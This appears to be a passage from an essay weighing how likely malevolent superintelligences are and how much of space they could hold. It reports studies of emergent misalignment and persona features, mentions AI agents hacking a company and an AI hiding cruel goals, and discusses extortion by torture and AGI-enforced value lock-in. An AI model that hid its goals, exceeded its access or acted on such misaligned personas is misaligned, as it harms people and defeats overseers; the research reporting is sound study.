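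At least one real AI has had its sign reversed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People chose the best of several continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices as a numerical reward, and training pushed GPT-2 towards text with a high reward. A penalty for drifting too far from the original GPT-2 kept the text natural. With perfect training, the probability of continuing a text *x* with the words *y* would be proportional to

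*ρ*(*y*|*x*) · e^(*r*(*x*,*y*)/*β*)

where *ρ* is the original model's probability, *r* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty.

While reorganizing their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The training therefore still kept the model close to natural language, but it now favored text with the lowest rewards, as if −*r* had replaced *r* in the formula. The researchers had told their raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training and only noticed the problem when it was over.

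The case supports Yudkowsky's worry about information, because the model could find the worst text only because people had trained the reward function to score it lowest. It also shows that a reversal can leave an AI competent. It's poor evidence about how often a reversed superintelligence would survive, since anyone who read a few lines of the output could see the problem, and the output was obscene rather than cruel.

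Bad labels in one subject can have an effect similar to that of the stray minus sign, even when the code has no bug. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models trained on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial answers, with the harmful answer marked as better. The models then preferred harmful answers on general questions too. A control group trained on pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer one marked as better, did not. Language models trained on the same harmful pairs changed much less than the reward models.

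### Cruel characters in language models

Training a model to behave badly on a narrow task can make it behave badly more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the study's publication in *Nature*, the trained model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to around 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers suggested that AI should enslave humans. The researchers found the effect in other models too, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

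The 20% comes from eight questions that the researchers selected. On 48 preregistered questions, the rate was 6% (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). The controls are more informative than either rate. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational code was just as flawed, so the difference seems to lie in whether the examples imply a malicious assistant that slips flaws into a customer's program or a helpful one that supplies them for a lesson.

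In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment to eight kinds of bad advice, including health, law and car maintenance. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 questions in each field, with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. A model trained on bad car advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

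Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, by giving it higher scores for wrong answers. A score contains far less information than a written answer, yet the model still became misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes contained references to taking on a "bad boy" persona. They infer that broad misalignment may be easy to specify because the model already contains a representation of it.

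They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They compared the features of GPT-4o before and after training on wrong answers. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment responds to speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models removed much of the misalignment.

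A language model learns from human writing to imitate many kinds of people, including villains. Training it on bad advice may strengthen its tendency to imitate villains, which would explain why it also behaves badly in other areas. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) recommends asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave in other situations.

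Later work partly supports this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, strengthened single features in four open models and got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. But training on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, so such text seems to teach a model what a villain is without making it act like one. Training on questions and answers made from the same material did reliably cause misalignment.

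Nadaf tested whether the cruel character exists before the harmful training starts. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice on identical text, with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless the first time and cautious the second, and recorded the pattern of differences in the model's internal activity. Blocking this pattern while training the model on bad advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random pattern of the same size hardly changed the rate. Adding the first pattern to the model before any training on bad advice raised the rate from zero to as much as 45.4%.

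The result is less clear than it looks, because the block also stopped the model from learning the bad advice and may have removed its ability to play any bad character. Nadaf also studied only one model, and it gave slightly more misaligned answers after training on the educational version of the insecure code (4.5–8.0%) than after training on the insecure code itself (1.8–5.2%). The control that made the original experiment striking therefore does not seem to work for every model.

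*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. Across 12 combinations of models and data, a question was more likely to get an evil answer if the original model represented it as similar to the training data (the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73). The paper also reports that no general direction of misalignment carries over from one trained model to another. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. If this view is right, narrow training makes a model behave badly in patches, and such a model is further from having a cruel goal than a consistent villain would be.

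A small amount of training can turn a helpful model into one that sometimes gives malicious answers. This makes accidental malevolence more plausible than if someone had to design a cruel AI from scratch. An alien civilization that trained its AIs on its own writings would presumably teach them about its own villains, and might run into the same problem. If so, many civilizations could produce malevolent AIs for the same reason.

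These experiments fall far short of producing a superintelligence that tortures people. Wang and colleagues count any answer that promotes illegal or unethical actions as misaligned, so advice to rob a bank counts even though it doesn't express a wish for suffering. Even the trained GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to most questions. Its makers could also reverse the change, since training on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment. They could have detected the problem early, too. In some of the experiments, the toxic persona was already more active when only 5% of the training data was harmful, a level at which the model gave no misaligned answers on the test.

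The repairs may not be as good as they look. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarizes experiments in which later training on harmless data hid the misalignment from general tests, but the model still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data. Repairs can also make misalignment worse. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from the persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, although they tried it only once, on a small model.

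A superintelligence would differ from these models in ways that could make a cruel character more or less likely to last. Its builders would probably train it for much longer and on many more tasks, which would give them more chances to notice a cruel character and remove it. But if the AI already had cruel goals and understood its situation, it would have a reason to hide them. Nobody has shown that a persona produced by fine-tuning turns into a goal of that kind. Serious misbehaviour by AI agents is not by itself evidence of cruelty either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and found a motive other than cruelty.

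### Malicious builders

Some builders might want a cruel AI. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) point out that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. They worry about what such people could do with advanced AI, or with whole brain emulation, which would run copies of human minds on computers.

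Sadists are a small part of the population, but the people who gain control of an AI are not a random sample of it. Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people often rise to power. In the earlier example, sadists produced a malevolent AI in one civilization in 10,000. If sadists are ten times as likely as others to gain sole control, the figure rises to about one in 1,000.

Better alignment wouldn't stop a sadist from building a malevolent superintelligence, because a method that makes an AI do what its builders want would also work for a sadist. It could even increase the number of malevolent AIs, if sadists' projects would otherwise have failed and produced indifferent ones.

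A sadistic ruler would not necessarily create suffering on the scale of an s-risk, though. Many cruel rulers have mainly wanted power and have tortured people who opposed them, but a ruler who had won completely would have no opponents left. A ruler who enjoyed watching victims suffer could watch only a limited number. Astronomical suffering would require the ruler to want more of it without limit, or to give the AI a goal that has no limit.

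Fanatics might create a malevolent superintelligence more readily than sadists. *David Althaus's Shortform* warns that fanatics may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on "wrongdoers", who could include everyone who doesn't share their ideology. A fanatic has a reason to punish all of them, including those he will never see. Fanaticism also doesn't require an unusual personality, so whole movements can share this aim, and committees and elections protect less well against a movement than against one cruel person.

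### Spite and threats

Competition could favour AIs that like to hurt others, even if their builders aren't cruel and their code has no bugs. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches s-risks, calls an agent spiteful if it is intrinsically motivated, at least under some conditions, to stop other agents from getting what they want. A vengeful agent is spiteful in this sense because it wants to harm those who wronged it, whether or not this deters anyone.

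Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* describes several ways training could select for spite. The simplest is a tournament. Suppose two AIs play a game, and on each turn an AI can either add one point to its own score or take three points from its rival. Adding a point is the better move if developers keep the AI with the most points in total, but taking three points is better if they keep whichever AI beats the other. After enough tournaments, the winner may take satisfaction in its rivals' losses, because wanting them to lose led to the right moves every time.

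Spite can also benefit an AI because others fear it. An AI that enjoys fighting, even when the fight harms it, can make demands that a peaceful AI could not, and its rivals may give in to avoid the fight. This works only if they can tell that it is spiteful. In some models from evolutionary game theory, preferences about others' wellbeing give no advantage if nobody can observe them. Superintelligences might be able to inspect each other's code, which would make spite more useful, but they could then also see which AIs are trustworthy and cooperate with those.

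An AI might also learn to value retaliation by imitating people, who often retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them. Training can leave excessive punishments uncorrected, too. Suppose a group of AIs learns to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. The threat prevents any betrayal during training, so the AIs never carry out the punishment or learn to soften it. The first betrayal after training could then lead to endless revenge.

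The Center on Long-Term Risk considers a general desire to do others great harm rare in humans, but vengefulness ubiquitous. People take revenge in experimental games even when they know they will never meet the other player again, which suggests that they want revenge for its own sake, although the desire evolved as a deterrent. In a study of 1,261 people, cited in a comment on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, spitefulness correlated at 0.74 with psychopathy and at 0.59 with sadism. If AIs resembled people in this respect, a spiteful AI would tend to have other cruel traits too. According to another comment, the comparison between AI training and evolution holds only if AIs compete with each other during training, which language models had not done at that point.

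An AI with no spite at all may still find torture useful as a threat. Suppose it threatens a benevolent AI, and let *q* be the chance that the benevolent AI gives in, *G* what the threatener would gain, and *C* what it would cost to carry out the threat after a refusal. If the threatener can commit itself in advance, the threat is worthwhile when

*qG* > (1 − *q*)*C*.

Torture could take far fewer resources than a superintelligence could give up to prevent it. If the gain from a successful threat (*G*) is 1,000 times the loss from carrying out a failed one (*C*), the threat is worthwhile once its chance of success exceeds 1 in 1,001. When the chance is close to that, nearly every threat would fail and the threatener would have to carry it out, so the most torture would come from threats that hardly ever work.

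If the threatener in the example knows that the benevolent AI will certainly refuse, *q* is zero and the threatener gains nothing from the threat. But a spiteful threatener enjoys carrying out the threat, so *C* may be negative, in which case the threat is worthwhile even if it always fails. Spite and extortion therefore reinforce each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk also sees a danger in removing spite from AIs that share human values, because rivals might offer worse deals to an AI they don't fear. It expects this effect to be small and thinks reducing spite is still somewhat more likely to help than to harm.

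Yudkowsky argues that *V* also makes threats more dangerous. If an AI represents everything people value in *V* and can't resist extortion, the most effective threat against it is to bring about the outcome that *V* scores lowest. Threatening to torture people wouldn't work on a paperclip maximizer, because it would give up resources to save paperclips but not to save people.

### How the routes add up

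Malevolence is very rare among possible goals, since most of them ignore other minds, but civilizations don't choose goals at random. A species that wants a benevolent AI must build one that understands other minds and responds to how well their lives go, and an AI would need much the same knowledge to torture them effectively. An AI whose goal has a sign error already has that knowledge, one that acts like a villain learned to do so from records of how people treat each other, and one that practices extortion needs a victim someone cares about. Malevolent AIs should therefore be much more common among AIs built by agents who care about minds than among all possible AIs.

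This limits the lead that benevolent AIs could have. Suppose, using invented numbers, that for every 10 million benevolent AIs there is 1 malevolent one from sign errors, 100 from cruel characters that survive training, 1,000 from malicious builders and 10,000 from conflict. That makes 11,101 malevolent AIs, so benevolent ones would outnumber them by about 900 to 1. If engineers made sign errors impossible, the lead would still be about 900 to 1, but if they prevented the malevolence that comes from conflict, it would rise to about 9,000 to 1.

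Benevolent superintelligences could outnumber malevolent ones by a million to one only if every route to malevolence were rarer than one in a million. Careful engineering could nearly eliminate sign errors, so it is easy to believe they are that rare. It is much harder to believe this of cruel rulers, religious or political fanatics, and AIs that gain something by making threats, because none of these routes requires anyone to make a mistake.

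## Which values spread furthest through space

Benevolent superintelligences could outnumber malevolent ones and still control much less of the universe. Suppose a million benevolent AIs each stay at their home star while one malevolent AI spreads through 100,000 galaxies. If an average galaxy has 100 million stars, the malevolent AI holds 10 trillion stars, ten million times as many as all the benevolent AIs together. Turchin avoids this problem by assuming that any two AIs have about the same resources. But an AI's territory depends on whether it expands, when it starts, how fast it travels and how soon it runs into a neighbour. Its values could affect at least the first three.

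### Self-replicating probes

A civilization that spread through space would probably send machines. A self-replicating probe uses the materials and energy it finds at one star to build copies of itself, which fly on to other stars. The civilization has to make only the first probes.

Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a civilization spanning many stars could start to colonize the entire reachable universe with modest amounts of energy and resources. They think humanity could probably do it. In their scheme, a single solar system sends a probe directly to every galaxy within reach, and each probe makes copies that spread to the stars of its new galaxy.

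*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) gives figures for a smaller project. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which one square kilometre of solar collectors in space could gather within hours. The probe would cross the Milky Way's disk in about 10 million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would be enough to reach every system within 100 light years. These figures leave out the energy lost at launch and the fuel needed to slow down on arrival, so a real mission would need more energy. Nobody has yet shown that travel between stars is possible.

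If expansion takes so few resources, it's hard to prevent. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) points out that a civilization stays at home only if everyone in it agrees to, because a single decision to launch a fast, self-replicating spacecraft is enough to start an expansion. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) similarly argues that a civilization that already fills a galaxy would reach others if the inhabitants of any one of its 100 billion solar systems had even a very mild preference for going further.

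Whoever launches the probes decides what they do when they arrive. A mostly kind civilization could therefore end up with a cruel frontier if a few cruel members launched first. A superintelligence that controlled every launch could prevent this, but the probes would then spread its own values.

Some AIs might not want to expand. Ivliev discusses Sergey Popov's suggestion that rational AIs would find large-scale expansion unattractive if its main motives are prestige and romance. Ivliev replies that an AI would still want to observe other systems and keep backups of what it values far from home. That gives nearly any AI a reason to leave its own star, but it could keep backups in a few star systems without spreading across 100,000 galaxies.

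### The grabby civilizations model

How much space one civilization can take depends on how many others are expanding. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates this with a model of grabby civilizations, which expand fast, last long, visibly change the space they hold and prevent new civilizations from arising there. The model has three unknowns: how steeply the chance of a new grabby civilization rises with time, when most of them appear, and how fast they expand.

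The steepness comes from how hard it is for a civilization to evolve. Life has to begin and then pass through several stages. A stage is a "hard step" if it would usually take much longer than the planet stays habitable. With *n* hard steps, the chance that a planet has completed all of them by time *t* is proportional to *t*^*n*. If there are six, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 2^6, or 64. Medical researchers use the same mathematics to model cancer, which typically requires six or seven rare mutations in one cell.

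Earth's history gives a rough estimate of *n*. On planets that complete every hard step in time, each step takes the same time on average, however difficult it is, and the time left over at the end has the same average. Earth's habitable period of about 5.4 billion years should therefore divide into *n* + 1 roughly equal parts. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests four hard steps, but life appeared after only about 0.4 billion years, which suggests twelve. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate and consider 3 to 12 plausible. Two durations from one planet are weak evidence, but the argument requires only a few hard steps.

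Under the power law, most civilizations should appear late, which makes humanity look surprisingly early. There is plenty of time for others to appear, since 95% of stars last longer than the Sun and some last roughly 2,000 times as long. With six hard steps, we would be among the first 11% of civilizations even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years, and among the first 1% if planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years.

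Hanson and colleagues argue that if grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, no new civilization can appear after that, so any civilization that finds itself in empty space has to be early. They estimate when grabby civilizations appear by treating today's date as typical, with humanity equally likely to hold any place in the order of appearance. Our date can be evidence even if our descendants never become grabby.

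Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light, because we see none in the sky. If they expanded slowly, we should see some of their territories, many of which would look larger than the full Moon. But if they expand at nearly the speed of light, their probes arrive soon after the light that would reveal them, so most places from which anyone could see a grabby civilization would already belong to it.

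Simulations turn these estimates into a map. Each one places possible births of civilizations at random in space, with dates that follow the power law, and deletes every birth in a place that an earlier civilization has already reached. The remaining civilizations grow until they meet. The results suggest that grabby civilizations control 40–50% of the universe today, that each will eventually hold about 100,000 to 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

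The earliest civilizations in the simulations tend to end up with the most space, while later ones fill the gaps. Since the model has every civilization expand at the same speed, all differences in size come from luck in timing and location. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* justifies the shared speed by arguing that any ambitious civilization will probably reach the same practical limit. If that is right, and kind and cruel civilizations appear at similar times, each group's share of the territory should roughly match its share of grabby civilizations.

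The share of space controlled by civilizations with particular values need not match their share of all civilizations. According to the grabby aliens model, we should expect another civilization to have existed in our galaxy only if more than 10,000 civilizations fail to become grabby, meaning to expand through space, for every one that succeeds. If the ratio is close to that, a tiny minority of civilizations holds nearly all the territory, and the values of the rest hardly affect who controls the universe.

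### Quiet neighbours

Simon Friederich and Sylvia Wenmackers, two philosophers of science, argue that we can't infer from our early appearance that grabby civilizations exist. Suppose only 1,000 civilizations will ever appear if grabby ones fill the universe, but a million will if they don't. We would be certain to be among the first 1,000 in the grabby universe, but would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of it in the other. Finding ourselves that early therefore favours the grabby universe by a factor of 1,000. But if the grabby universe was a million times less likely than the other before we considered this evidence, it would still be 1,000 times less likely afterwards.

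Friederich and Wenmackers think we have no good way to choose the starting odds, because we would have to imagine knowing the physics and history of the universe without knowing our own place in it, which is very unlike our actual state of mind. They compare the inference to the Doomsday argument, which concludes from our place among all humans that humanity will probably end soon. They also show that reasoning of the same form can support the opposite conclusion. If grabby civilizations will fill the universe, almost all observers will live inside one, much later than today. We live earlier and outside one, which would count against the idea that grabby civilizations will fill the universe.

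Another problem is that the hypothesis depends on five claims. Civilizations have to be fast, long-lasting, visible and hostile to newcomers, and their births have to follow a power law. If each claim had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 3%.

These objections should make us less confident that grabby civilizations exist, but they don't affect the geometry much. If several civilizations expand at the same speed, the earlier ones will still get more space. If none expand, each will have about one solar system, so the territory held by benevolent and malevolent civilizations will be roughly proportional to how many there are of each. If expanding civilizations are too rare to meet, each can spread only until the expansion of space puts other galaxies out of reach. Turchin's assumption of equal resources is most reasonable in the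 last two cases.

Friederich and Wenmackers also argue that fast-spreading, long-lasting civilizations may be quiet. Small probes could take fuel from planets' atmospheres without enclosing stars or doing anything else we would notice. Drastic changes could attract enemies, or signal that a civilization intends to drive others out. Two civilizations that tolerate each other can keep expanding through each other's space, but if both insist on a monopoly, they have to stop or fight where they meet. The most widespread civilizations might therefore be those willing to coexist with others that are willing to do the same. Ivliev also expects quiet expansion, through small, carefully controlled groups of machines.

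Coexistence requires only that AIs leave each other alone, so benevolent AIs wouldn't necessarily have an advantage even if malevolent ones had trouble finding partners. An indifferent AI could share a galaxy with a torturer for billions of years if the torturer never touched its machines.

### Selection for expansion

Some values encourage expansion more than others. Other things being equal, the civilizations with the most territory will therefore tend to have the values best suited to taking it, a pattern Jim Buhler calls the Grabby Values Selection Thesis. For example, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible will want every galaxy it can reach, but one that finds empty space beautiful might not expand.

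Buhler separates selection between civilizations from selection within them. Within a civilization, groups with different values may race for new territory. Suppose one group expands whenever it can, while another expands only when it is safe. If the cautious group races separately, it falls behind. If its members join the other group to make it safer, they slow it down and may lose their positions to less cautious people. In 1998, Hanson described how such a race could produce colonists who, far from home, mainly valued whatever kept them at the front.

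Buhler considers selection within civilizations the stronger effect, unless value lock-in comes early. Such selection needs many competitors and a lot of time, so it doesn't occur if one superintelligence takes over before the first launch and its values stay fixed.

Buhler also argues that concern about suffering slows expansion, so the most powerful civilizations probably don't care much about suffering. An AI that hates suffering might refuse to use worker programs that feel pain, even if they build probes faster. It might also avoid founding colonies that it couldn't supervise, or prefer empty space to space that could fill with misery. One reader of his essay added that if reaching the most advanced technology requires creating programs that suffer, civilizations that refuse to create them will lose to those that are willing. Refusing might be only a small disadvantage if there are other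 ways to reach that technology.

The argument applies to some benevolent AIs more than others. An AI that mainly wants to prevent suffering may hesitate to create trillions of new minds, while one that mainly wants to create happiness has a strong reason to expand quickly. Selection could therefore leave benevolent AIs with plenty of territory but give more of it to those that accept more suffering in exchange for more happiness. One AI that would do well is Sotala and Gloor's, whose colonizing robots suffer because painless ones would take longer to design.

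Maxime Riché describes a longer series of filters, most of which operate before a civilization leaves its planet. He is interested in the people or other agents who do most to shape what a spacefaring civilization becomes. On Earth, they might be the ten most influential people in AI if power is concentrated, or the top 10,000 if it isn't. He suggests that they emerge from a series of contests in which the winner takes nearly everything:

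- Among forms of life, the one that produces spacefaring civilizations fastest gets most of the resources. Riché expects this to be life based on carbon and water.
- Planets that stay habitable for billions of years produce most of these civilizations.
- On each planet, one intelligent species, probably the first, becomes dominant.
- Regions with good land, energy and transport grow strongest, although Riché thinks this contest may matter less than the others.
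- States that reward science and economic freedom overtake other states.
- Companies that sell digital products on a huge scale gain the money and computers to build advanced AI.
- A few individuals gain control over the first superintelligences.

Some civilizations never spread through space because they destroy themselves, their economies stagnate, or they lose the intelligence or scientific culture needed to build spacecraft. Evolution may also push the survivors toward similar values. For instance, any species that lives in groups has to deal with cheats, and may develop norms of fairness and punishment as a result.

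Riché infers that the agents who shape spacefaring civilizations are probably more alike than the huge range of possible alien values suggests. He calls his review shallow and leaves out the arguments against this inference. Many of the filters are guesses based on one planet's history, and some of the later ones seem to describe the United States in the 2020s. Those might not apply to a hive species with no companies or an old empire with no rival states.

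Even if Riché is right, similar civilizations need not be kind. He expects the winners to cooperate well but thinks they are also likely to seek power or status. Althaus and Baumann warned that people who rise to power are more often malevolent than average. Strong filters would make civilizations resemble one another, so a large number of them would be weaker evidence about the ratio of benevolent to malevolent AIs.

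### Expanding first and pursuing other aims later

Shulman argues against the idea that ruthless expanders must win. He imagines two civilizations that start to colonize an otherwise empty region at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who live rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Locusts seem likely to take almost everything, since they divert no resources to happiness.

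But the Eudaimonians can expand almost exactly as the Locusts do, building more probes at every stop and creating happy lives only when further expansion is no longer worthwhile. Until then, the only extra thing their probes carry is the instruction about what to do afterwards, which might add a billionth to the data on board. Most of a probe is engines, fuel and shielding, so Shulman estimates that the instruction might slow it by one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

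A handicap of a trillionth could be decisive if the race went on forever, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones and take all the space beyond them. The expansion of the universe prevents this by putting all but a finite number of galaxies permanently out of reach. Random differences, such as the distances between stars or collisions with dust, would matter much more than the handicap.

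The argument works for nearly any goal that benefits from more resources, including malevolent ones, so a torturer would also do best by expanding first and torturing later. The argument assumes that probes keep their instructions for billions of years, and that their owners will leave almost all resources unused until the race is over. A civilization can program its probes to wait, but its leaders may not wait themselves if they want happiness or revenge in their own lifetimes.

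Expansion also uses up resources. At the frontier, both sides might dismantle whole solar systems for a slight gain in speed. Shulman expects the Eudaimonians to do this at first, then stop once the extra speed no longer brings them enough new territory. They therefore keep most of the last systems they reach, but may have dismantled some of the earlier ones.

The example also leaves out any existing inhabitants of the region. A benevolent AI that found an inhabited planet couldn't use it for fuel, and might want to help the inhabitants or ask their permission to stay. The AI would have to give up some planets and material, but this need not slow its expansion much, because one probe could stay to help while its copies flew on.

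### Delay and speed

The cost of kindness depends on whether it makes an AI start later or travel more slowly. In a static space with no rivals, an AI that expands in every direction at speed *v* for a time *T* fills the volume

*V* = (4/3)π(*vT*)³.

A one-million-year delay in a billion-year expansion reduces *T* by a thousandth, so the AI reaches about 0.3% less volume (1 − 0.999³). Travelling 10% more slowly reduces the volume by about 27% (1 − 0.9³).

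| Handicap in a billion-year expansion | Volume lost |
|---|---|
| Starting 1,000 years late | 0.0003% |
| Starting 1 million years late | 0.3% |
| Starting 100 million years late | 27% |
| Travelling 1% more slowly | 3% |
| Travelling 10% more slowly | 27% |
| Travelling at half the speed | 87.5% |

A delay matters less the longer the expansion lasts, but a lower speed always reduces the volume an AI reaches by the same share. Delay therefore matters most for an AI with close neighbours. In one of Hanson and colleagues' scenarios, where civilizations expand at half the speed of light, half of them first meet another between about 490 million and 2.2 billion years after they start. One in a hundred does so within 19 million years. If an AI had only 19 million years before it met rivals on every side, waiting one million of them would reduce its volume by about 15%.

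The difference between starting late and travelling slower is clearer when two AIs compete directly. Suppose they are 200 million years' travel apart and each point in space goes to whichever reaches it first. If they are equally fast but one starts a million years late, it still gets 49.75% of the distant space instead of 50%. If they start together but one is 10% slower, the slower one gets at most a sphere with a radius about 4.7 times the distance between their homes. The faster one gets everything outside, provided its probes can fly through or past the slower one's territory. It would need 2 billion years to close off the sphere, though, and other civilizations might well have filled the space by then. If the speed difference were Shulman's trillionth and the AIs started 10 light years apart, the sphere would have a radius of 5 trillion light years, far more than anyone could ever reach.

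Most of the disadvantages of benevolence in expanding through space seem to be delays. A civilization might spend 10,000 years making sure that its AI is benevolent before it launches anything, or debating whether to expand at all. In a long expansion, skipping even a million years of this work would gain a civilization almost no territory, and would make it more likely to build an AI that nobody wanted.

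A delay that recurs at every stop lowers the AI's average speed. Suppose painless construction robots need an extra 1,000 years at each galaxy, and the flight to the next galaxy takes 4 million years. The AI is then 0.025% slower and loses less than 0.1% of its volume. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) similarly finds that flight between galaxies takes far longer than any other part of the process. Between neighbouring stars, where a flight might take only 20 years, two extra years per stop would make the AI 9% slower. It could avoid most of this slowdown by sending probes straight to distant galaxies, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose.

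Refusing to expand reduces benevolent AIs' share of territory far more than any of these. Suppose benevolent AIs outnumber malevolent ones by 900 to 1, as in the invented example of the different routes to malevolence. If only half of the benevolent AIs expand, but every malevolent one does, the lead among expanding AIs falls to 450 to 1. If kindness also makes the benevolent AIs expand 10% slower and start a million years later, their lead in territory is about 327 to 1. If only one benevolent AI in 1,000 expands, malevolent AIs hold more territory even at equal speeds.

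In this simple calculation, speed alone couldn't reverse a large lead in numbers. If every expanding civilization travels at more than half the speed of light, none can be twice as fast as another, so the fastest can fill less than eight times the volume of the slowest in the same time. Malevolent AIs would have to travel 100 times as fast as their benevolent rivals to make up for a million-to-one disadvantage.

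### Cruelty and indifference

Cruelty doesn't directly help an AI spread through space. Running tormented minds takes energy and computers, just as running happy ones does, and neither makes a probe fly faster. If malevolent and benevolent AIs both diverted a tenth of their effort from expansion, both would lose ground to AIs that diverted nothing, but the ratio of malevolent to benevolent AIs would stay the same. Indifferent AIs like the Locusts would probably spread furthest.

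Malevolent and indifferent AIs can use suffering workers when that saves time, and can take inhabited planets, but benevolent AIs have scruples about both. Selection could therefore reduce benevolent AIs' lead over malevolent ones, even though it doesn't favour malevolence itself. If indifferent AIs gain territory and fill it with workers that feel pain, selection could also increase suffering without increasing the number of malevolent AIs.

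Among both benevolent and malevolent AIs, selection favours goals that can never be fully achieved. An AI whose goal is to protect one species can stop expanding after building some backups, while one whose goal is to maximise happiness can use every star. Malevolent AIs built by fanatics would therefore probably hold more territory than those built by sadists who want only a limited number of victims.

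Conflict is the main exception, because cruelty might win territory once AIs meet. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether grabby civilizations fight over territory or keep peaceful borders. If threats work, an AI that tortures to back up its threats could take space from neighbours that care about the victims. Suppose there is one malevolent AI for every million benevolent ones, with equal territories, and it persuades all 12 of its neighbours to hand over their territories. It then holds 13 territories, and the benevolent AIs' lead in territory falls to about 77,000 to 1. It could also threaten a new ring of neighbours, who might be millions of light years away and would have had a long time to decide how to respond.

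## Whether an AI's values would stay fixed

The leads in territory calculated above belong to AIs that were benevolent when they set out. Filling a large region of space takes hundreds of millions of years or more, and many of its stars will shine for far longer than that. If benevolent AIs stop being benevolent during that time, their initial number hardly matters. The claim that they would outnumber malevolent ones therefore depends on value lock-in, meaning that their values stay fixed, for far longer than anything human has lasted.

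DiGiovanni points out that an AI judges every plan by its present goals. This gives the AI a motive to keep those goals, but doesn't show that it can. The best-known argument that it could is in *AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a human can. The paper counts values as locked in, even if they still change somewhat, when powerful actors become very unlikely to adopt any from outside a much smaller set than before.

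### How an AI could keep its goals

Human rulers die, and they can't determine exactly what their successors will want. An AI's goals exist as digital data, which a machine can copy without loss. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill retells the argument of *AGI and Lock-In*. He describes a hypothetical government that has no rivals and wants to keep its constitution forever. The government builds an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it, and gives the AGI control of every police and military machine. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident can destroy them all. From time to time it reloads the original AGI, which checks that the versions in service still have their original goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

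To illustrate how much protection the copies could give, suppose each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of random damage that alters its goals. A single copy would almost certainly be damaged within a billion years. If three copies compare themselves every year and overwrite any that differs from the other two, altered goals can spread only if two copies are damaged in the same year. The chance of this is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)² per year, or 0.3% over a billion years. With five copies, three would have to be damaged in the same year, and the chance of that over a billion years is about one in 100 million.

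Comparing the five copies to find errors works only if they fail independently. If all five contain the same mistake about what counts as a mind, they will agree, and the comparison won't reveal it.

The checks by the original are necessary because a working AI has to learn, and learning might change what it wants. An AI whose goal was stored separately from the rest of its thinking could learn any number of facts without changing its goal. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that humans seem to store their values as a mixture of many habits, intuitions and rules of thumb. If AGI is similar, new experiences might occasionally shift its values, and comparing it with the original would be the way to detect this. But the original would not know what its successors have learned. It would have to judge minds that may be far more capable than it is, based on arguments it may not be able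 to follow.

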